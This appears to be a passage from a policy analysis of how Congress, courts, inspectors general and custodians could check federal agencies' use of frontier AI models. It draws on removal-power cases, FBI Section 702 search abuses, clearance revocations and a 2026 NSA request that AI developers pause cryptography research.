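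Congress can also regulate how a commission acts, even if it cannot protect the members from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned generally applicable procedural rules, and lists quorum and supermajority requirements among the remaining options. A rule requiring four of five votes to release a key would therefore probably survive, as would Senate confirmation. The general law on acting officials does not let a president fill seats on such commissions temporarily, so if he dismissed the members, the key would stay locked until the Senate confirmed new ones or he made appointments during a long recess.

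This makes the Senate the main safeguard, but a weak one when the president's party controls it. The Court has also not decided whether party-balance limits are constitutional. If it struck them down, a president and a friendly Senate could fill four seats with allies.

The Court also did not settle whether a president may directly dismiss "inferior officers," who are supervised by a presidential appointee, if a court or a department head chose them. A public custodian approved by a panel of judges could fall into this category. The ruling is already affecting smaller bodies. A day after *Slaughter*, the justices declined to hear the case of a fired member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which handles federal employees' appeals, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*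 (Birle, 2026) reports that a federal appeals panel considered dismissals at two little-known boards in November.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the existing body most like an AI commission, because it oversees intelligence agencies rather than businesses. Congress created it in 2004, after the September 11 attacks, and made it independent in 2007. It reviews counterterrorism programs and has access to classified records, but it can only advise and report. In a court brief, Members of Congress (2025) described its oversight of two surveillance powers: Section 702, which lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications from American companies, and Section 215, which the NSA used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2014 a majority of the board concluded that the phone program lacked a legal basis, and Congress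 ended the program the following year.

The board has five seats, and one party may hold at most three. Members serve staggered six-year terms. In January 2025, Trump dismissed all three Democrats. A Republican seat was already vacant, so only one member remained. This was two short of a quorum, so the board could no longer open investigations or issue reports in its own name.

Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Their case was harder than Rebecca Slaughter's in one respect, because the law that created the board doesn't explicitly require the president to have cause to dismiss its members. The Justice Department argued that Congress had therefore given them no protection from removal, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). The two replied that Congress had introduced fixed terms in 2007 and deleted an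 older clause under which members served at the president's "pleasure", according to MLex's summary of their brief, *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025).

Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the fired members on May 21, 2025. He wrote that unlimited power to fire them would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee," as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. Six weeks later, a D.C. Circuit panel suspended his decision in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). In October, the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The appeal was still undecided on November 13, 2026, when James's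 *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) urged the judges to side with the board.

The members still have a respectable argument, because a board that only investigates and reports is close to what the *Slaughter* majority said Congress may create. But because of the delay, a victory can no longer return Felten to office. He could have stayed until January 29, 2026, at the latest, according to the order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028.

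An AI charter should therefore expressly protect members from removal and account for what happens when a body stops working. Emptying the oversight board's seats ended its scrutiny and left the surveillance agencies free to carry on. If a commission had to approve each use of a model, emptying its seats would leave the model locked, so a president would gain nothing unless he could also install replacements.

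### Holders whom the president cannot dismiss

Congress could instead give a share of the key to people outside the president's reach. The table compares five candidates.

| Holder | Main legal limit | Main practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Members chosen by Congress | They may investigate and report, but not enforce laws or veto decisions | Party leaders can pressure them |
| Federal judges | They decide particular cases and requests, not general policy | They usually hear only the government's side and lack engineers |
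| State officials | Valid federal law overrides state law | They lack clearances and secure facilities |
| An allied government | US export rules may cover the model and its keys | It depends on American intelligence and military protection |
| A private trust | Courts may treat it as part of the government if officials choose its directors | It can do little against a federal order or a raid |

**Congress.** In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court held that an election commission could not enforce the law while congressional leaders chose most of its voting members. A closer precedent is a 1991 case about Washington's airports, in which the Court struck down a veto that Congress had given nine of its own members over the airports' managers. The Court reasoned that agents of Congress could not exercise the veto if it was executive power, and that Congress had to pass a law if it was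 legislative power. Giving congressional appointees a share of a key would look much like that veto, though they could read logs without raising this constitutional problem.

Even a position in the legislative branch may not protect an official from removal by the president. The administration is trying to remove Shira Perlmutter, who leads the Copyright Office in the Library of Congress. Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reports the administration's argument that the *Cook* ruling does not entitle her to stay during her lawsuit.

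**Judges.** Federal judges serve for life, and Congress can remove them only by impeachment. The chief justice already picks eleven of them from the lower courts to sit on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance. A similar court could consider each request to unlock a model, as judges do with applications for search warrants. The surveillance court denied 11 of about 34,000 applications from 1979 through 2012, which suggests that refusals would be rare, although it also made the government change some applications. Even so, an agency that has to explain its purpose to a judge in writing may drop its worst ideas beforehand.

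**States and allies.** A governor who held a key could refuse to cooperate, because the federal government cannot force state officials to administer a federal program, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Printz v. United States* (1997). But Congress could pass a law taking the key away from the state. Two states with governors from different parties would be more credible than one. An allied government would be even harder to command. Around 1960, American and British officers each held one of the two keys needed to launch Thor nuclear missiles from England. But that arrangement gave Britain a say over weapons on its own soil, whereas an AI key would give a foreign country a veto over what American agencies do at home, which few members of Congress would vote for.

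**A private trust.** *Slaughter* gives this option some support, because Roberts mentions the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as bodies that Congress has chartered without giving them executive power. But an administration could try to take over the trust, as happened to the US Institute of Peace, a nonprofit corporation that Congress founded and whose directors the president chooses. In March 2025 the administration dismissed most of the directors, and three days later officials entered the institute's headquarters with police help. A judge ruled the takeover unlawful in May, but an appeals court suspended her ruling in June. A trust whose directors the government never appoints has a better claim to be private, but officials could enter its vault just as easily. It should therefore keep its share in a device that erases its contents if someone forces it open.

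A private trust and a court could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The trust would employ the engineers and hold the share, releasing it to an agency only after a judge had approved a specific request. An official who wanted to misuse the model would have to deceive both the judge and the engineers, and the president could not dismiss either of them.

### Slowness, capture and divided responsibility

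Roberts opens his opinion with Alexander Hamilton's classic argument against dividing executive power among several people, which is that a plural executive loses "activity, secrecy, and dispatch." Officials facing a cyberattack would add that they cannot wait for five commissioners to convene. Defenders of a commission can answer that most protective work needs no key, and that members could be on call for the rest, as judges are for urgent warrants.

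A commission that cannot act at all is a more serious problem than one that takes a few hours. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum when Trump dismissed Wilcox in January 2025. Proskauer's *Removable At Will* (2025) points out that without a quorum the board cannot decide appeals in unfair labor practice cases, which stalls them indefinitely. An AI commission without a quorum could lock a developer out of its own model. The developer should be able to unlock the weights together with a second custodian, so that a missing quorum blocks only the agency's access.

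Commissions can also fall under the influence of the people they deal with. Roberts argues that agencies insulated from the president often become more subservient to Congress. That matters less here than for a regulator, because Congress has neither the hardware nor the staff to run a frontier model. Influence from the NSA is more dangerous, because commissioners who depend on it to explain what a request means will tend to approve the request. Like a private custodian, they need their own engineers, whom the agency may not recruit.

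Hamilton's other complaint was that shared power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility." If a commission refused to unlock a model and an attack then succeeded, the president could blame the commissioners, and voters could not remove them. Recording each commissioner's vote, and publishing it once secrecy allows, would show who had decided what. It would not make the commissioners answerable to the public, but a country that wants someone able to refuse the president has to accept some loss of accountability. Congress could reserve the right to overrule a refusal by passing an ordinary law.

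## Enforcement by inspectors general and congressional intelligence committees

If an agency broke the limits on its access to a model, its inspector general and the House and Senate intelligence committees would be the most likely to investigate. Such overseers have exposed serious breaches of access limits before, but usually after the fact and sometimes years late. Since January 2025, inspector general offices have also lost many of their leaders and staff.

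### What inspectors general can demand

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from inside and reports to both its head and Congress. The president appoints the inspectors general of the large departments, with the Senate's consent. Inspectors general can demand their agency's records and subpoena documents from outsiders, but they can only recommend changes. The U.S. Code's *Inspectors General* chapter bars the head of the agency from stopping an audit, an investigation or a subpoena.

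Unlike most agency heads, the heads of several departments that handle secrets can block their own inspectors general. Under the U.S. Code, the attorney general may halt an inquiry to prevent the disclosure of sensitive information or "significant impairment to the national interests." The secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security have similar powers. Those three secretaries oversee all the lead agencies that set up the 2026 testing process for AI models, which are the Treasury itself, the NSA (part of Defense) and CISA (part of Homeland Security). An official who blocks an inquiry must give written reasons, which go to Congress, so at least a few members would learn of it.

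An NSA employee who saw colleagues misuse a model could report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, had found it urgent and credible. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, and it became public within weeks, but Trump dismissed him in April 2020.

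### What the committees can do

The two intelligence committees write the annual bill that authorizes intelligence spending, but the appropriations committees provide the money. The intelligence committees can hold hearings, in secret if necessary, and issue subpoenas. If an agency defies a subpoena, the committee has to rely on the Justice Department to prosecute or on a lawsuit that may take years.

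The law requires the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. For the most sensitive covert actions (secret operations to influence events abroad), the president may limit notice to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each committee. These members can do little with the information if they may not share it with colleagues or expert staff. The CIA began using harsh interrogation methods on terrorism suspects in 2002 but did not tell most members of the Senate committee about them until September 2006, on the day President Bush acknowledged the agency's secret prisons.

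Using an AI model to look for flaws in a foreign network would normally count as intelligence collection, so the full committees should hear of it. If an agency used the model to manipulate a foreign election, the president could limit notice to eight members of Congress.

### National security letters

A national security letter lets the FBI demand phone, email and financial records without a judge's approval. Congress made these letters much easier to issue after the September 11 attacks, and in 2006 it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to check how the FBI was using them.

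The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) covered the years 2003 to 2005. The office's staff interviewed more than 100 people and examined 77 case files at four field offices. *Frequent Errors In FBI's Secret Records Requests* (Solomon and Gellman, 2007) reported that they found 22 possible breaches of FBI or Justice Department rules in a sample of 293 letters, and that some of these may have broken the law. The FBI's field offices had made more than 143,000 requests in those three years but reported only 26 possible violations. One letter can contain several requests, but that cannot explain so large a gap, so the field offices had evidently missed or ignored most of their own breaches.

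The review also found more than 700 "exigent letters," in which FBI staff asked phone companies for records immediately, citing an emergency and promising legal papers later. Often there was no emergency. The practice began in 2003 and continued into 2006. *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), a later report by the same inspector general, quotes the assistant director in charge as saying that "there was never a timeout period" to check for compliance. In April 2007, a month after the first report, he still did not know about another improper practice, in which phone companies alerted the FBI when someone used a particular number.

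The FBI then banned exigent letters, set up a compliance office and began to track its requests electronically. A second review in 2008 found progress, but also more violations from 2006. The inspector general found violations that the FBI's own reporting had missed, but only after Congress ordered an audit, and by then some were already three years old.

### FBI searches under Section 702

The FBI holds some of the communications the government collects under Section 702, and its staff may search them for Americans' names or phone numbers. A search must seek foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts and be reasonably narrow. These rules are the closest existing parallel to a limit on prompts, because in both cases the agency lawfully has the system and only a rule about purpose separates proper use from misuse.

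FBI staff broke the rule on a large scale from about 2016 to 2021, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division discovered the problem by reviewing searches and reported it to the surveillance court. In 2018 the court held that the FBI's procedures, as applied, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI then required users to give a reason for each search for an American, but let them pick one from a menu.

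Improper searches continued for three more years. FBI staff looked up people arrested during the 2020 protests, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They ran the donor searches as "batch jobs," which apply one justification to a whole list of names, so a single bad decision could produce thousands of violations. Automated prompts to an AI model would carry the same risk.

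A software change helped more than the court's warning. The FBI's systems had included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so many employees searched it without realizing it. In mid-2021, the FBI reversed the default and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches.

| Twelve months ending in November | Reported FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
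| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2025 figure comes from an FBI letter described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The 2021 peak came mostly from one investigation into foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure, the kind of work an agency that protects AI companies would do. The 2022 figure was still 86 percent below the 2020 figure.

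In April 2024, Congress wrote many of the FBI's new rules into law and required prior approval for nearly every search for an American. The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to less than 1 percent in the year after the law passed. In that year, Justice Department lawyers found 127 violations among 9,089 searches. Of those violations, 68 failed the legal standard, 37 of them because of typing errors. The inspector general took these assessments from the lawyers and did not check individual searches.

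The figures also leave out an unknown number of searches. In August 2024, the department's lawyers learned of a filter that let FBI staff choose someone from a list of a foreign target's contacts and read that person's messages. Using the filter amounted to a search, but the system didn't record it or require approval. The lawyers had no direct access to the system and relied on logs the FBI sent them. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later turned it back on with proper record-keeping. The lawyers thought most of the unrecorded searches had probably met the legal standard, because each one narrowed an earlier search, but nobody can verify this. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the real totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown.

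Few employees faced serious consequences. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI ruled on more than 800 incidents and found negligence in six. It suspended access for the six employees involved and retrained them. It referred one other employee for investigation of possible deliberate or reckless misconduct.

Public exposure still depends partly on the executive branch. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the surveillance court's March approval lets collection continue for up to a year, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of misusing the program and illegally keeping a court's criticism from the public. If the accusation is true, officials can delay the publicity that is supposed to restrain them.

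### The CIA's search of Senate computers

In 2009, the Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating the CIA's interrogation program. Its staff read CIA records at an agency facility, on a network that the CIA had installed and ran. They kept their own work on a separate drive on that network. In January 2014, CIA employees searched that drive because they believed the staff had obtained internal documents the agency had never meant to share.

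This breach lasted a few weeks at most. CIA director John Brennan disclosed the search to the committee's leaders in mid-January, apparently thinking it justified, and the agency's inspector general opened an investigation on January 30. When Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, publicly accused the CIA in March, Brennan said of the hacking allegations that "nothing could be further from the truth," according to VICE News.

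The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014), released on July 31, largely supported the committee. It found that two lawyers and three computer specialists had improperly accessed the drive or arranged for others to do so. After Brennan ordered a halt, the CIA's security office started its own unauthorized investigation and reviewed some of the Senate staff's emails, according to *CIA director reverses himself on Senate spying* (2014). Senate aides also said the agency had used hacking tools and a fake user account. A US official disputed the claim about hacking tools and told Dilanian, an Associated Press reporter, that there had been no malicious intent.

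Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation, and an accountability board that Brennan had appointed recommended no punishment. The committee published a summary of its findings on interrogation that December, almost six years after the program ended.

The inspector general showed independence here by contradicting the agency's director. But the committee had been working on computers the CIA controlled. Anyone who audits an agency's use of AI should keep their notes and copies of the logs on systems the agency cannot access.

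### The dismissals of 2025 and the state of the offices in 2026

On January 24, 2025, four days after he returned to office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. Shane (2025) reported in *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings* that they included Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general. Storch had earlier held the same post at the NSA. The law required Trump to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but he did not properly provide either.

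Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, according to FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*, but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm, as Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) explained, and that Trump could lawfully dismiss them again after giving notice. Spector reported for Reuters that the officials had also asked for back pay, but Reyes put the case on hold. In effect, the law gives an inspector general a month's delay and an explanation, which is less than the for-cause protection members of many commissions had before *Slaughter*.

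By June 2026, Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general, and in 2025 his administration had withheld money for the council that coordinates their work (Newhouse, 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*). The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit group, found that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department was 19 percent smaller in July 2026 than at the end of 2024, and that inspectors general were publishing fewer reports (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz, 2026) also describes canceled reports and deleted web pages. Whistleblowers may have become more cautious too, as lawmakers from both parties warned in October 2025 after Defense Secretary Hegseth and budget director Russell Vought took steps affecting the watchdogs (Newhouse, 2025, *Hegseth, Vought actions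 heighten fears about inspector-general independence*).

Inspector general offices can still do serious work. The Justice Department's office published its review of Section 702 that same month, under an acting inspector general. But the FBI's deputy director, Dan Bongino, declined an interview, and the office chose not to try to compel him. The FBI also rejected the office's recommendation to record the requests for politically sensitive searches that the deputy director denies. The FBI's own audit unit had more than a dozen vacancies, and its leader resigned after learning that the FBI would eliminate the position.

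### What overseers would need for AI

Some members of the intelligence committees, including Senator Warner and Representative Himes, have spoken publicly about agencies' access to AI models. It is unclear whether a committee or an inspector general has formally reviewed what agencies do with the models they test, and any such review might be classified.

The unrecorded FBI filter is another reason to send full logs to an outside reader automatically. The approved software could be designed not to answer a prompt until the inspector general has received a copy. The law should also stop department heads from using their national-security powers to block access to these logs. Otherwise, a secretary whose department misused a model could keep its inspector general from reading the evidence.

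The inspectors general and the committees would both need their own engineers, as a custodian would. The Justice Department's lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches in a year, or about 175 a week. An AI agent could send that many prompts to a model within minutes, so reviewers would need software to pick out the suspicious ones.

Several months passed between the discovery of the FBI's filter and its deactivation. An inspector general who finds a comparable gap in an AI system should be able to have access cut off the same day. But federal law bars inspectors general from taking on operating duties, so that they do not end up auditing their own decisions. Congress cannot simply give the power to a committee either, because that would be much like the veto the Supreme Court struck down in the case about Washington's airports.

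An independent custodian whom the president could not dismiss could solve much of this problem. If the inspector general reported a suspected breach, the custodian would block the agency from running the model until a judge had reviewed the evidence. The inspector general would only investigate and report, and the custodian would hold the power to stop the agency. The agency should still be able to monitor the network during the block, so that it can keep defending the model.

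### Whether fear of exposure is enough

Defenders of the existing system can argue that these cases understate its value, because nobody counts the abuses that officials avoided for fear of an audit. Some evidence supports this. Several FBI employees told the inspector general that colleagues considered the burden of later review before searching Section 702 data, and some called the penalties for improper searches "FISA jail." But none of the employees interviewed said they had held back themselves.

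The timing also suggests that fear of penalties can explain only part of the fall in searches. The largest drop followed the 2021 software change, two years before the FBI introduced its current penalties. Searches fell another 90 percent between 2023 and 2024, when the penalties were in force, but by then staff also needed a lawyer's approval, and some searches were left out of the count because of the filter.

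Fear can also deter useful work. FBI and Justice Department officials worried that staff were skipping searches that might reveal a threat. An engineer responding to a break-in at an AI company might also hesitate. The rules should therefore treat typing errors and honest mistakes differently from deliberate misuse, as the FBI's rules now do.

Deterrence probably works best on employees who expect to face the same overseers next year, and is much weaker against leaders who can replace those overseers. A president who planned to use a protected model to stay in power would have little reason to fear a report from an inspector general he could dismiss with 30 days' notice.

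## Classification and security clearances as government leverage

An agency that protects AI developers can gain power over them, even if it never uses their models, by deciding which discoveries are secret and who may know about them. US classification rules normally don't cover a private company's own work, but close cooperation with the government can bring that work under the rules. Employees then need clearances, which the executive branch can withdraw with little interference from the courts. In late 2026 the NSA was considering a clearance requirement for AI research on codebreaking.

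### What officials may classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs most official secrets. The president, the vice president, designated agency heads and officials they authorize may classify information on eight subjects, including cryptology and science related to national security. They may classify only information that the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls, and they must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

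A developer's own weights and research normally fail this last condition, however dangerous they are. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access, and no agency originates a company's weights. An agency that held the weights in its own facility, under a contract that let it decide who sees them, would have a better argument that it controls them. If a company already holds classified contracts, federal rules let officials classify a discovery of its own only if the discovery incorporates classified information the company already had, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it.

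Two statutes go further and restrict private work. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen using public sources. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows such a ban. A model that could explain a working bomb design might contain such data, but the Act doesn't cover hacking or AI research in general.

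The other statute is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. It lets officials withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to reveal the invention if they believe that publishing the application would harm national security (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). The Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. Agencies imposed 356 that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and rescinded 40. The Navy sponsored 168 of the new orders and the NSA only two.

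Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government helped to fund, but some bind private inventors who took no public money. Agencies imposed 53 of these "John Doe" orders in fiscal 2007, and at that time nobody had successfully challenged one in court, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An AI developer can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent, and companies usually keep weights and training methods as trade secrets anyway.

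### How cooperation brings private work inside

Suppose the NSA gives a developer a classified warning about how a foreign intelligence service plans to break in. The developer's engineers write a repair plan that repeats details of the warning. Those parts of the plan are now classified too, and the engineers may not show them to colleagues who lack clearances. The company still owns the model weights, but the government controls who may read parts of the company's plan for defending them.

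Joint work can bring more of a company's information under classification, because the government can classify what the company produces for it under a contract. If agency staff and company engineers test a model together, the agency can classify its own results, as it already does with its benchmark for covered frontier models. The company might then be unable to discuss its own model's measured abilities with most of its staff.

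Funding can have the same effect. In 1980, after Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, had applied to the civilian National Science Foundation, the NSA offered to pay for part of his research. Adleman refused because he feared that the NSA would control what he could publish. A 1985 presidential directive declared that federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, but it still allowed the government to classify exceptions. An AI developer that accepts government money for a secure data center should therefore settle in writing which results remain its own.

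### The power to withdraw a clearance

A clearance is the executive branch's judgment that it can trust someone with secrets. Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board handling federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the denial. The Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting whom to trust is a task for the executive.

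*Egan* concerned an administrative board, and the Court left Congress free to provide for review. But lower courts have read the decision broadly. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that courts have no power to hear even some constitutional challenges to an individual clearance decision. An engineer who lost a clearance after objecting to an agency's use of a model would have to show that the case was about something other than the agency's judgment of the engineer.

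The Trump administration used this power against named opponents in 2025. In March the president ordered agencies to end access to classified information for Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and others, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the whistleblower in the 2019 Ukraine case. In December Judge Amir Ali blocked the revocation of Zaid's clearance while his lawsuit continued, because officials had not assessed him individually. They could still revoke it through the normal process.

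Trump also issued orders against law firms that had employed his opponents or taken cases he disliked. The orders suspended the firms' clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and four different judges struck the orders down between May and June 2025. In the Perkins Coie case, Judge Beryl Howell held that *Egan* did not prevent review, since the president had punished a whole firm without judging anyone's trustworthiness. The government appealed. Despite the defeats in court, the threat won concessions from nine other firms, which had made deals with Trump and promised about $940 million in free legal work between them.

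The case closest to AI security involved SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. One of its executives, Chris Krebs, had led CISA until Trump fired him in 2020 for vouching for the security of that year's election. In April 2025 Trump revoked Krebs's clearance and suspended all other clearances held by SentinelOne employees pending a review. Krebs resigned a week later. SentinelOne did not sue. It said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected little effect on its business. Such an order would seriously disrupt an AI developer whose core researchers all needed clearances.

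### The cryptography pause of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic was still publishing its models' attacks on encryption. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. They had also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

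Private talks with the government had begun that summer. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could break encryption. They had not broken it yet, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

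VandeHei was not sure that all three had complied. Two unnamed people told Reuters that they had, in a December 6 report that Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of the two people said Anthropic had held off since October, and both said Google had effectively stopped in November. The New York Times had earlier reported that the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

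On December 2, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), NSA and CISA publicly announced in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat." The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight technology companies supported the push and that the NSA did not specify which systems were affected.

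Outside experts had to guess from hints, and Christopher Soghoian (2026) collects several of their guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred that an ordinary computer might be able to attack the 256-bit elliptic curves that protect much of the internet. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusts that one such curve was "broken." Cryptographers call a system broken if any attack on it needs less work than its designers intended, even if nobody could yet carry out that attack.

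In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. They had reported these promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, to which both companies now planned to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. They had withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

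The companies defended their testing as a way to give defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. They did not mention a pause, but their defense reads like a polite objection to the NSA's request.

Reuters reported the next day that the NSA was considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold government clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and limiting what commercial users can do with AI in this field. It also wanted a first look at any significant codebreaking results. The agency had sent its proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether they would be binding or who would enforce them. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast released that day that the government was right to decide "who sees what when."

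The first-look proposal comes closest to government use of the models. If a company's model finds a weakness and the NSA's codebreakers learn of it before anyone else, the agency gets an intelligence tool without running the model, holding its weights or prompting it. A charter that forbade all three would not prevent this. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying, but the NSA runs the procedure's secretariat, and agreements with private partners can restrict what the government discloses.

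The NSA's conduct so far gives some grounds for trust. The agency responded to the companies' findings by publicly urging a switch to stronger encryption, which would make its own eavesdropping harder. Even Soghoian, a critic, calls the agency the most useful source of technical information in the episode. But outsiders cannot tell whether it already knew of the weaknesses or is exploiting them while the switch continues.

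### The voluntary review of the 1980s

The NSA had tried to slow cryptography research before. In 1978 it obtained secrecy orders on two private inventions, an encryption device by the Wisconsin professor George Davida and a voice scrambler by a group in Seattle. Both orders ended within months, after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for a compromise with the universities. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed a voluntary system in which researchers would send the NSA their papers before publication, and the agency could ask for changes but not insist on them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

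Some researchers took part, and the NSA asked for changes in only a few papers. The arrangement did little damage because authors who disagreed could publish anyway and people remained free to do the research. The 2026 request, however, stopped the research. It also went to three companies that want government contracts, security help and permission to export, so they are less free to refuse a "voluntary" request than a tenured professor was.

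A precedent from the 1970s resembles the present case more closely. While designing the cipher that became a federal standard, IBM's researchers discovered a powerful method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. After talks with the NSA, they strengthened the cipher against the method and kept it secret. It stayed secret for about fifteen years, until academics who had discovered it independently published it around 1990. This is some evidence against Soghoian's prediction to Reuters that the NSA's new effort is doomed because foreign companies will do the same research. But few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s, and they had no AI systems to help them.

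### Where a binding rule could come from

If a company rejected the NSA's proposals, the classification order would give the agency little power over work it had neither funded nor commissioned. Officials could make clearances a condition of a contract, or ask Congress for a new law. A rule forbidding private researchers to publish mathematics would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

Export law gives the government a faster way to restrict who works on a model. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI, the June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and also covered the company's foreign employees. The justification RUSI quotes, about "emerging and foundational technologies," closely follows the wording of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under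 that law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The law also exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual court review of agency action, although a company can still bring constitutional claims.

The directive showed that the government could remove foreign staff from a project by letter, without classifying anything or requiring clearances for American employees. The NSA's proposed clearances would have a similar effect on cryptography, since the government normally gives clearances only to citizens. A Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

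### Who could still see whether a firewall holds

Classification would make every check on the protecting agency harder to use. A company with a classified contract needs clearances for its chair, its top executive and its security officials, but it can formally exclude other directors from classified information. Most of the board might then have to approve an agreement with the NSA without knowing what the agency does under it. Employees who saw misuse could report it only to people cleared to hear about it. If they told the wrong person, they would risk losing their clearances and therefore their careers.

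In court, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash had asked for the accident report, and the Air Force said that releasing it would reveal secret equipment. The justices accepted this without reading the report. Decades later, one victim's family obtained the report, which described poor maintenance and contained no details of the equipment. The government could invoke the same privilege if a developer sued over misuse of its model. The developer might also need lawyers with security clearances, which the government can suspend.

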